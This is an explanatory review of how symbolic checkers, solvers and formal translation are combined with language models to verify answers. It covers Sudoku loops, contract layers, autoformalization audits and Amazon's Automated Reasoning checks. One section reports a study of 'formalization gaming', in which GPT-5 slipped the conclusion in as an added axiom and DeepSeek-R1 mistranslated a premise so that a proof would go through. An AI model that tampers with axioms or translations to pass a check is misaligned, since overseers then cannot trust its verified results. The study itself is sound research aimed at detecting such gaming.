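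Their main evidence is the fall in SATNet's accuracy from 98.3 per cent on puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits to 3.2 per cent on puzzles with 17 to 34. *SATNet* (2019) had reported 98.3 per cent even on puzzles with rearranged cells, and took this as evidence that the network had learned the rules of the game. But the rules don't depend on the number of given digits, and a program that applied them would have rejected the network's wrong grids on the harder puzzles.

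Newer networks do much better. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024) describes a network called AKOrN, tested on puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, that keeps improving as it takes more steps on a puzzle. Its best result, according to Kong and colleagues, is 89.5 per cent, from a vote among 4,096 attempts at each puzzle. A system called NeurASP satisfied every constraint after training on 25 examples. Its network only reads the digits from images, and a solver with the rules written in solves the puzzle. A purely neural system that had to learn the rules needed 216,000 examples. But if NeurASP's network misreads a 3 as an 8, the system will at best correctly solve a different puzzle.

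Kong and colleagues propose a loop that combines a network with both a checker and a solver:

1. The network proposes a completed grid.
2. The checker returns the grid if it is valid. Otherwise it reports the specific fault, such as two 5s in row 3.
3. The network uses the report to try again.
4. After a fixed number of failures, an exact solver takes over.

Anything the loop returns either satisfies the constraints or is a verified proof that no solution exists, provided that the checker and solver are sound and the constraints and clues are the intended ones. This follows because the loop has only two exits, one through the checker and one through the solver. The argument makes no assumption about the network.

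Using a network on a typed Sudoku wastes time, because a fast solver takes about 2.7 millionths of a second and the network takes about a hundredth of a second, several thousand times as long. Kambhampati and colleagues also concede that a conventional planner, where one exists for the problem, can be far more efficient than their loop. The combination is more useful for problems without a fast solver. Kong and colleagues report that in one delivery-routing task with time windows, a network working alone broke the constraints on 38.22 per cent of routes, and a method with up to ten rounds of refinement reduced this to 0.03 per cent. They also cite a system that raised GPT-4's score on a programming test from 80 to 91 per cent by feeding back the results of software tests. This result supports their case less strongly, because the model wrote the tests itself and a faulty program can pass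 them.

Kong and colleagues answer four objections, the strongest of which, in their view, is that larger models will eventually make checks unnecessary. One of their replies is that GPT-5 solved only 33 per cent of a set of 100 unusual Sudoku variants. Such scores date quickly. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025), which introduced the set in May 2025, reported that the best model solved fewer than 15 per cent without tools. Kong and colleagues also cite the theorem of Xu and colleagues but, as the diagonal argument showed, that theorem allows errors to be extremely rare. Their argument about computing time is more durable. Checking a grid takes less than a millionth of a second, so even if a network were right 99.99 per cent of the time, catching the remaining errors and sending those puzzles to a solver would take little computing time.

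They say their argument would be refuted if a purely neural system broke the constraints on fewer than 1 per cent of puzzles in a preregistered test that differs from its training data. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Sudoku Solving on Sudoku Hard* (2026), a leaderboard for what appear to be the same harder puzzles, listed a neural solver at 94.1 per cent. That failure rate of about 6 per cent undercuts their claim that such systems fail on more than 10 per cent, but it is still well above the 1 per cent threshold for refutation.

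A second objection is that a language model can already call a solver when it needs one. Kong and colleagues partly agree, but the model may answer without making the call, formulate the problem wrongly or ignore the result, so they want the surrounding software to make the check compulsory. They list LLM-Modulo among the systems that leave the check to the model, although that system returns a plan only after all the hard critics have accepted it.

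The third objection is that real constraints are messier than Sudoku's. The proposed answer is to certify the parts that can be certified. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a neural network estimates toxicity. This is reasonable so long as users know that the certificate covers only the bonding rules, since a molecule can obey them and still be poisonous.

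Finally, Kong and colleagues consider replacing the symbolic checker with a language model that translates or judges the answers. They say that a model translating answers for a sound checker is a case of their own design, while a model acting as judge will sometimes accept wrong answers. With a translator, however, errors can still enter through the translation, which their theorem assumes is correct.

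### Letting the model supply the facts

Checkers and solvers need premises. A language model can supply many facts that nobody has written down as formulas, but it also contradicts itself. In ordinary logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion, because they can never all be true and so no counterexample is possible. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, therefore use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not entail every conclusion.

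To evaluate a basic claim, such as "Valium is a sedative", the reasoner queries the model twice, once to see if it can verify the claim and once to see if it can refute it. There are four possible combinations of replies.

| | Model can refute | Model cannot refute |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can verify** | Contradiction | True |
| **Model cannot verify** | False | No information |

The system asks each question several times and permanently stores the majority reply, so that a claim's value cannot change during a proof. The reasoner then combines the stored values according to the rules of the logic.

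Allen and colleagues prove that this reasoning is sound and complete, so the reasoner can derive everything that follows from a set of premises in this logic and nothing else. The proof is short because the logic already had a sound and complete proof method that works for every possible assignment of values to the basic claims, and the model's stored replies are one such assignment. The theorem doesn't depend on the model's accuracy and would hold even if the replies were random. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that wrong facts lead to wrong conclusions, as in any other database.

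They measured accuracy separately, using 800 question-and-answer pairs from two factual tests. They scored it with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall for true and false claims. For three large models of 2024 and 2025, asking both questions instead of asking once whether the claim was true raised the score from 0.63 to 0.70 on one test and from 0.66 to 0.74 on the other. But the higher scores cover only the claims that received a definite verdict, about 59 and 58 per cent of the total. The models contradicted themselves on roughly 30 per cent of the claims, both verifying and refuting them.

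In a demonstration on drug safety, the researchers entered 228 statements, including some deliberately false rules, such as one classing all benzodiazepines as non-addictive. Because Valium is a benzodiazepine, the reasoner inferred that it is non-addictive. GPT-4o refuted that conclusion, and the system recorded a contradiction. The system found 92 contradictions, 25 of them about opioids, and could still reason about everything else. The demonstration took 760 seconds, almost all of it spent querying GPT-4o. The logical inference took 0.006 seconds.

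This is useful for finding errors in a database when the model has the correct information. But if both contain the same error, the model verifies the false claim and does not refute it, so the reasoner treats it as true.

### Putting a contract around each model call

The fourth design borrows from *design by contract*, an established method in software engineering. A contract states what must be true before a piece of software runs (*preconditions*) and after it finishes (*postconditions*). Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, puts a contract around every call to a language model.

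Each call has up to five phases. The software first checks that the input has the right structure, such as a date in a date field, and then tests the preconditions. After an optional intermediate step, the model generates its output, and the software tests the postconditions. If a test fails, the software can send the model the error messages, including those from earlier attempts, and have it try again up to a set limit.

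If reliable tests all pass, the output has the properties they test for. How useful that is depends on which properties the programmer chose to test. For example, an airline might require its chatbot's answers to name a deadline and link to the relevant page, but the reply that misled Moffatt did both.

When the tests keep failing, the software can keep the wider system running by returning a safe default or the model's raw output. If the developer chooses the raw output, the user gets an answer that failed its contract. Users of an application with a contract layer therefore need to know which answers, if any, are unverified.

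Leoveanu-Condrei measures a contract's reliability by its success probability, which he estimates as the observed share of test runs in which every condition holds. To simplify the calculation, he groups the conditions and multiplies the groups' success rates as if they were independent, though he acknowledges that they may not be. If two groups each pass 90 per cent of the time, this gives 81 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 80 per cent, if they never fail together, to 90 per cent, if they always do. He says that the contracts do not yet formally guarantee that data types are checked correctly, and he plans to prove properties of the layer in Lean.

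### Logic at the entrance, similarity at the exit

Many practical systems mix exact and approximate checks, and a guarantee for one part can easily seem to cover the whole system. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, which helps a court-recognised expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices.

Before the model writes anything, a logical procedure checks whether the expert has supplied enough information. One rule requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or the party concerned and a description of the damage. The procedure, called a *tableau*, opens a branch for each alternative and blocks the model only if every branch fails. The method is sound and complete for rules of this kind and, as expected, it caught 100 per cent of missing inputs in the tests. However,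 it checks only whether inputs are present, so a wrong serial number can still pass.

The finished text is harder to check. HAIMEDA extracts identifiers, dates and numbers from the input and the output and compares them. Sigloch and Benzmüller give the example of a report in which BF-1HTJ0, ending in a zero, becomes BF-1HTJO, ending in a letter O, which an exact comparison flags. Whole statements have no single correct wording, so the system uses five measures of shared words and meaning to score how similar each one is to the source material, and flags those that score too low.

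In 100 test runs for each component, the system detected 83 per cent of fabricated identifiers and other structured details, 76 per cent of fabricated phrases and 72 per cent of fabricated statements. It detected only 65 per cent of statements the model had omitted. Even the exact comparison missed 17 per cent of the false details, because it depends on hand-written patterns to find the values. Similarity checks have a more basic weakness, because a false statement can closely resemble a true one. "The pump failed before the repair" and "the pump failed after the repair" share nearly all their words but could mean that different people are to blame.

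HAIMEDA still saved time in a trial with one expert, who wrote three reports with it and three without. It halved his writing time and cut his total time by 30 per cent, although his final review took twice as long.

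## Does the logical formula mean what the sentence means?

Checking the solver's verdict and reporting it accurately don't help if the formula misstates the question. A solver can compare a formula only with other formulas, not with an English sentence. The assumption that the formula matches the sentence is therefore usually the weakest one behind a guarantee about an ordinary-language answer. Program specifications raise the same problem.

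### What gives a formula its meaning

The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B". A natural translation is Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B), where ∧ means "and". Someone could rename the symbols to get P(a) ∧ Q(b) ∧ R(a, b), and a solver would treat the result in exactly the same way. The name "Cube" is a hint for human readers and has no effect on the logic. A formula has a meaning only relative to what the survey calls an *ontology*, which has three parts:

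- The *signature* is the list of available symbols, with the number of things each one applies to.
- The *labelling* gives the intended meaning of each symbol, such as "x is a cube".
- The *theory* is a set of background axioms, such as "no cube is a tetrahedron".

A translation is faithful if, under those meanings and axioms, the formula holds exactly when the sentence is true. Most systems produce only the formula, so users have to guess what each symbol means from its name. In the bereavement fare case, a symbol called TravelCompleted would not specify what counts as travel, but the solver would still return a verdict.

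A sentence doesn't determine which vocabulary to use. The survey gives three translations of "Every student passed some exam", in which ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y" and → means "if … then":

- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
- ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
- ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

The top formula treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. The middle one treats passing an exam as a single property of the student, so it can't represent which exam the student passed. The bottom one uses grades, so a solver needs an extra axiom linking grades to passing before it can combine the formula with a rule about people who have passed. All three are defensible, and the best choice depends on what the other sentences are about.

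Even with a fixed vocabulary, the sentence has two meanings. The students may have passed different exams, as in the top formula, or there may be one exam that they all passed:

∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y)))

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) call a sentence ambiguous if it has several defensible translations in the same ontology that are not logically equivalent. They audited FOLIO and MALLS, two collections of sentences and reference formulas that researchers use to grade translation systems. People wrote the formulas in FOLIO, and GPT-4 generated those in MALLS. Of 275 FOLIO entries, 17.8 per cent had ambiguous sentences and 42.5 per cent had wrong formulas. Of 100 MALLS entries, the figures were 51 and 42 per cent. Most of the wrong formulas were grammatical but had the wrong meaning. The two reviewers, both trained in logic, initially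 disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous in 10 per cent of FOLIO entries and 13 per cent of MALLS entries.

These errors had made models look worse than they were. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored 50.9 per cent against the original FOLIO formulas and 74.2 per cent against the corrected ones, or 82.7 per cent when only unambiguous sentences were counted.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

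Because reference formulas take a lot of work to write, most researchers judge a translation by whether the solver then gives the right answer. Suppose a problem has the premises "Every student passed some exam", "Ana is a student" and "Ben is a student". The writer means that the students may have passed different exams, but the system translates the first premise as "There is one exam that every student passed". The system will correctly conclude that Ana passed an exam, but it will also conclude that she and Ben passed the same exam, which doesn't follow from what the writer meant. A test that checked only whether Ana passed an exam would not reveal the mistake.

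When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on FOLIO's original formulas, its verdict differed from the dataset's answer only 18 per cent of the time, which means many of the wrong formulas must have produced the expected answer. The audit also corrected 8.4 per cent of the dataset's answers. A high score on final answers is evidence that a system will do well on similar questions, but it doesn't establish that the formulas are faithful.

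That assumption also becomes less likely as problems get longer. If a model translates each sentence faithfully with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten sentences of a problem are right is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60.

If a model translates each sentence into logic correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 36 per cent chance of translating twenty sentences without a mistake. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting ten sentences all right, it would need to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time on each. At Gemma 4's accuracy of 82.7 per cent, the chance of getting all ten right would be only 15 per cent.

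Translation errors within one document probably aren't independent, since a model that mistranslates a term once may do so throughout. If each of ten sentences has a 95 per cent chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all ten are correct could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent, depending on how much the errors coincide. The final answer will be right more often than this, because some mistranslations don't affect it, but the guarantee applies only when the relevant translations are faithful.

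### Checking one translation with another

One remedy is *back-translation*, in which a model turns the formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a system that translates a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and that English into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether the two are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies the step that went wrong and the system repairs it, up to three times.

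They tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas agreed on 45 to 67 per cent of the rules, depending on the model and the code. The best arrangement, in which GPT-5.2 translated and Claude diagnosed the errors, raised agreement to 91 per cent for the transportation rules and 95 per cent for the wildlife rules.

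Agreement between the two formulas is limited evidence that the first is correct, because the original sentence is not used after the first step. Suppose a policy requires an application before the end of travel and within 90 days of the ticket's date, but the model leaves out the 90-day limit. An accurate back-translation will also omit the limit, and an accurate second formula will match the first. If the last two steps were perfect, the check would miss every error in the first. The check is informative mainly because rules that are hard to translate tend to cause errors at every step.

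A faithful first formula can fail the check when a later step goes wrong, so agreement isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, although Amrollahi and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient". In a small test, one of the researchers judged formulas without seeing the solver's result. He found 13 of 14 passing formulas faithful, with a minor slip in the other, but also 8 of 11 failing ones. Separately, a small language model compared the back-translation with the original rule. It flagged a serious difference in meaning for 16 per cent of the rules that passed and 29 per cent of those that failed, though its comparisons of legal text are unreliable.

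A simpler version compares the two English texts by their shared words. *VeriTrans* (Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues, 2026) accepts a translation if this similarity is at least 75 per cent, but acknowledges that this does not test whether the formula and the sentence have the same meaning. On 2,100 logic puzzles, the filter discarded about a third of the items without improving accuracy. The solver's verdict was right for 94.2 per cent of the items kept, compared with 94.5 per cent of all items. Formulas with higher similarity scores were, however, more often equivalent to the reference formula (98 per cent of those scoring at least 90, compared with 54 per cent of those scoring below 70). Overall, about 84 per cent of the formulas were equivalent, so the solver reached the right verdict from a wrong formula on at least a tenth of the puzzles.

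A model can also judge the translation directly. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to help find the first error in a mathematical proof written in ordinary language. Before Lean's result counts, a model scores how well the Lean statement preserves the premises, conclusion and overall sense of the original step. The system located the first error exactly, or correctly found none, in 81 per cent of 350 olympiad problems, while GPT-5.4 did so in 72 per cent when judging the proofs directly. This is a useful improvement, but any assurance that Lean checked the right statement still depends on a model's judgement.

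Brunello and colleagues use a model's judgement only to decide what people should review. Gemma wrongly flagged only about 3 per cent of the correct FOLIO formulas, so its flags were worth checking. Reviewers who started with the flagged entries could bring a dataset to 90 per cent accuracy by checking less than 20 per cent of it. Without that guidance, they would have to check over 76 per cent.

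Another approach is to translate the sentence several times and accept a formula only if the translations agree, as Amazon does in a commercial checker. If two translators are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if both misread the same ambiguous phrases, they could agree on a wrong formula up to 5 per cent of the time. For translations that disagree, the survey describes using a solver to find a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. A model then uses this concrete case to decide which formula fits the sentence. This can't help when the translations share a mistake.

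### Deriving the meaning from a grammar

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, avoid using a language model as the checker. Their system works out the possible meanings of a sentence from a grammar and compares them with the formula that a language model proposed. It has five steps:

1. A program checks that the proposed formula is well formed, for example that it uses each symbol with the same number of arguments throughout.
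2. The English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, analyses the sentence. Its analyses leave open the order of words such as "every" and "some", and another program lists the possible orders. For "Every student saw a teacher", this gives one reading with possibly different teachers and one with a single teacher.
3. An *adapter*, which follows fixed rules, turns each reading into a formula. It skips any reading that it has no rule for.
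4. The system matches the names in the proposed formula with those in the derived ones, treating "saw" and "see" as the same but not recognising synonyms.
5. Z3 looks for a situation in which the proposed formula and a derived one differ. If none exists, they are equivalent.

There are four possible verdicts. *Certified* means the formula is equivalent to at least one derived reading. *NotDerivable* means the search was complete and the formula matched none of the readings the adapter could handle. *Abstain* means the result was inconclusive, perhaps because the sentence had too many readings or Z3 ran out of time. *InvalidCandidate* means the formula was malformed. Since the adapter skips some readings, a NotDerivable formula could still be a legitimate translation.

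A certificate records the grammatical analysis, the chosen reading, the adapter's rules and the equivalence result. According to Clark and Katz, its soundness depends on the assumption that every reading the grammar and the adapter derive is an admissible interpretation of the sentence. This assumption is a claim about English, which the equivalence proof does not establish.

To compare the remedies, they built a benchmark of 2,000 long sentences with formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error.

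| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Best single model as judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three model judges | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Back-translation and second formula, majority of three models | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The majority vote was worse at catching errors than the best judge alone. Back-translation rejected almost everything here, but on the simpler sentences of ProofWriter, an established benchmark, a version using one model accepted 78 per cent of the wrong formulas. This is to be expected of a check that never goes back to the original sentence. The comparison used three small open models from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how well leading models would judge.

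Clark and Katz then tested whole reasoning problems from three benchmarks. The same small models translated the sentences, and a conventional reasoning program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question. They compared this with using uncertified formulas when no certified one was available.

| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certified formulas only** | | | |
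| Right, as a share of questions answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 25.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
| **Uncertified formulas allowed** | | | |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 88.0% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 79.0% | 92.8% | 87.4% |

Under the strict policy, the system made no errors in about 23,500 answers. Coverage was low because a single uncertified sentence blocked a whole problem, so the chance of getting an answer fell with each added sentence, just as the chance of an error-free translation does. On ProofWriter, allowing uncertified formulas tripled the number of right answers but also produced wrong answers to about 11 per cent of all questions. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the strict policy scores better only when a wrong answer loses more than about five points.

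Better translation models would raise the coverage only up to a point. FOL-Proof abstained on 22 per cent of ProofWriter's own reference formulas. In a separate test of model translations on that benchmark, its verdicts were 100 per cent accurate, but the researchers used only the 4,602 of 8,049 items that fell within the English it supports.

The certificates were also less reliable than the perfect record on answers suggests. FOL-Proof certified 52 model translations that disagreed with the benchmarks' reference formulas, 10 on the researchers' own benchmark and 42 on PrOntoQA. Of the 10, five involved real ambiguities of the "every student" kind. In the other five, a sentence of the form "Some A is not P" received a formula meaning that no A is P. All 42 PrOntoQA sentences had the form "As are not B", and the certified formula meant only that not every A is B. Similarly, "Completed trips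 are not refundable" could receive a certificate for "Not every completed trip is refundable", which would not settle Moffatt's claim.

Clark and Katz note that their accuracy would be 100 per cent if all 52 cases counted as genuine ambiguities, but they accept that in 47 of them people would not normally understand the sentence in the certified way. In those 47 cases, the assumption behind the certificate fails unless "admissible" means only that the grammar allows the reading. None of the errors led to a wrong answer in the reasoning tests, so a right answer is again weak evidence that the formulas are correct.

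The tests used controlled English, with sentences such as "Calm, blue things are warm." The system does not support unrestricted relative clauses, words such as "may" and "must", or the full range of tenses. A rule like "Passengers who have already travelled may not apply" has a relative clause, "may" and the present perfect, so the system would probably return Abstain for much of an airline's policy.

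Each benchmark also needed its own *profile*, a set of conventions for the adapter. For instance, "the cat" names an individual in RuleTaker, but "cat" names a class in PrOntoQA. Clark and Katz had a language model help write the profiles, tested them on examples that included benchmark cases, and then fixed them. A profile supplies much of the signature and labelling that a formula needs in order to mean anything, so it belongs to the trusted base. Because the researchers fitted the profiles to these benchmarks, the results may not carry over to a new subject.

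### Would a model bend the translation to get a proof?

A model that writes both the formulas and the proof could make its task easier by changing the premises. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this *formalization gaming*, which occurs when an unfaithful translation allows a proof that a faithful one would not. They define it by its effect so that they don't have to establish what the model intended.

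The study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a benchmark called Multi-LogiEval, and ran each condition three times. In the *unified* conditions, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and Lean proof together.

- *Baseline:* the model decided whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain.
- *Directed:* the model had to prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem ran once with "true" and once with "false".
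- *Nudged:* this was the same, but with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and without an example of reporting failure.

In the baseline condition, the models reported "uncertain" for 27 to 43 per cent of the problems, and 94 to 98 per cent of their "true" and "false" verdicts matched the benchmark's answer. When told to prove a wrong answer, they usually reported failure. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in any of the unified conditions. Nudging may have made unfaithful translations more common, since they were involved in 17 of the 49 wrong verdicts examined in the nudged condition, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two.

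The remaining 95 wrong verdicts came with proofs that Lean accepted and translations that Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, found faithful. A valid proof from faithful premises can't reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, so either the benchmark's answer was wrong, the wording was ambiguous, or the judge missed an error. The audit by Brunello and colleagues makes all three explanations plausible.

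In a further condition, the researchers separated translation from proof. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and a second call had to prove the theorem without changing them. The share of "true" and "false" verdicts that were right fell to between 70 and 91 per cent. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, and its errors came from mistranslating the premises in the first call. Part of the decline may be due to the design, because the second call could not send a faulty translation back for correction.

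Software can stop GPT-5's kind of tampering by comparing the axioms before and after the proof and rejecting any change, but it can't detect a premise that was mistranslated from the start. One FOLIO problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last Summer Olympics. The proof needs an extra rule connecting Tokyo with those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise into the same formula as the conclusion and answered "true". GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, but then reported "uncertain". A test of final answers would mark DeepSeek-R1 right and GPT-5 wrong. The judge did not flag DeepSeek-R1's substitution, and when the researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six in which it had missed an error.

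## What does "99 per cent soundness" promise in a commercial checker?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks. It is part of Guardrails, a set of safeguards in Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models. To address translation errors, people review the rules that the system extracts from a policy document, and several language models translate each answer separately. AWS launched the product in August 2025, promising "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the product's developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, reports soundness above 99 per cent. In the same test, the system approved only about 15 per cent of the correct answers, and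 about one approval in 18 was wrong.

### From a policy document to rules

The system first turns the customer's document into a *policy model*, a set of variables and rules that it reuses for every answer. A program splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can formalize and writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. If the model makes a syntax error, it receives the error message and tries again. The system then combines the results, merging variables whose descriptions are similar according to a statistical measure. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

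The formulas can express numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options, but not "every" or "some". An and colleagues chose this restriction because policies written for the public rarely need complicated uses of those words. The restriction avoids ambiguities like the one in "every student passed some exam", but the system still has to match ordinary words to the right variables. In *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, AWS calls the variables' descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. For example, if the variable tenureMonths is described only as "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" to 24 months.

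Customers can vet the policy model with a program that looks for unused variables and contradictory rules. They can also read each rule in SMT-LIB or in English produced from a fixed template, so that no language model can introduce errors into the wording. They can write test questions with expected verdicts, or have the solver generate scenarios and mark those that contradict the real policy. A *fidelity report* links each rule to statements in the document and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent it.

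Since June 2026, the system can also propose changes to the policy model until it passes the customer's tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This saves work, but the customer then needs new tests, because passing the old ones is no longer independent evidence that the rules are right.

An and colleagues tried vetting on Ryanair's refund policy. Early in the document, the airline says that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists exceptions, including one for passengers it denied boarding. The language model translated both passages as rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other whenever someone was denied boarding. Other problems came from the document itself. It offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear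 whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight, and a solver can't decide that.

Reviewers spent several hours vetting the rules. Before that, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 others. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the 44 and none of the 18. The reviewers had used some of the 62 tests while revising the rules and held back about a third. The improvement is encouraging, but 62 tests are too few to establish a very low error rate.

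### Seven possible verdicts

When a chatbot produces an answer, the language models translate the question and answer into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*, using the variables of the policy model *M*. A solver then compares them with *M*. The examples below use the rule that a passenger is eligible for a bereavement fare only if they applied before the end of travel.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
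|---|---|---|
| Valid | *M* and *P* entail *C* | "You have finished travelling, so you are not eligible." |
| Invalid | *M* and *P* entail the opposite of *C* | "You have finished travelling, but you are eligible." |
| Satisfiable | *M* and *P* entail neither | "You applied before the end of travel, so you are eligible." |
| Impossible | *P* contradicts *M* | "You are eligible, and you applied after the end of travel. Your refund is $200." |
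| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few of the models agree on a translation | The models disagree about what "travel" covers. |
| NoTranslations | The models can't express the text in the policy's variables | "Our lounge serves breakfast." |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | A very long answer with hundreds of claims |

The third example is Satisfiable rather than Valid because the rule gives a necessary condition, and the airline may have others. The system tests for Impossible before Valid and Invalid because the solver could derive both an answer and its opposite from contradictory premises.

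AWS advises customers to show users a Valid answer and to block or rewrite an Invalid one. For a Satisfiable answer, the customer's software can add the missing condition or ask the user about it. The product only reports its findings, so the customer's software has to act on them.

A Valid verdict covers only the claims the models translated. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The system might return Valid for this if the policy model has no variable for fake notes. It would probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but the customer's software has to check for that warning.

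AWS warns in its documentation that the translation "may contain errors" and describes only the solver's step as mathematically sound. The formal guarantee is therefore the usual one for a solver, and it depends on the rules and the translation being right.

### Can the visitor afford the park?

An and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40 per cent discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the final admission fee in credits, which are worth $1 each and sold in lots of five at 60 cents a credit. Using credits limits the discount to 25 per cent. A 10 per cent tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that she doesn't have enough.

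| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | $0 | $9 |
| Rest of the fee, in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with $15 of credits she has six cents left over, so the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. Two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted it anyway. Both correctly calculated the cost without credits as $35.75, but they dismissed credits because using them reduces the discount, and never calculated the total with them.

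The system's verdict was Satisfiable. In ordinary terms the chatbot was wrong, since the visitor has a way to get in. But the formulas don't specify whether she buys credits, so they allow one case in which she enters and another in which she doesn't. The system returns both cases, and a language model could use them to write a better answer, such as "Yes, if you buy 15 credits."

The verdict also depends on what "the final expense" means. The calculation taxes the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.125 admission fee instead, she would pay $35.94 with credits, and the cheapest visit would cost $35.75. The chatbot's "no" would then follow from the policy, and the two Claude models would have reached the right verdict. The solver's arithmetic is correct on either reading.

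### What the 99.4 per cent counts

For their main test, An and colleagues used ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They kept the original answers as correct examples and made faulty ones by removing conditions, reversing the answer or merging contradictory conditions. They also included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. This gave 377 items that a checker should approve and 186 that it shouldn't. They ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

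| | Approved as Valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

Amazon uses "soundness" to mean one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. The term *measured soundness* distinguishes this from logical soundness, which allows no wrong approvals. In this test, measured soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. Precision was 169/179, or 94.4 per cent, so 5.6 per cent of approvals were wrong. Recall was 169/1,131, or 14.9 per cent.

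Measured soundness is an observed rate, and a checker can score well on it by approving very little. One that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their measure and therefore also report recall.

They prefer measured soundness to precision because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. That is a sensible question for an operator, but a user who sees an approved answer needs to know how likely that answer is to be right, which precision measures.

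They compared the system with several others on the same items. LINC, Logic-LM and Proof of Thought translate a problem for a solver. FACTS Grounding, RefChecker and MiniCheck test whether a document supports an answer, while SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with others that a model generates. In the remaining comparisons, a language model judged the answer directly.

| Method | Measured soundness | Wrong answers approved | Precision | Recall |
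|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agreeing | 99.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.4% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 5.9% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| Proof of Thought | 88.8% | 33.9% | 81.2% | 72.2% |
| Model as judge, three verdicts agreeing | 98.2% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
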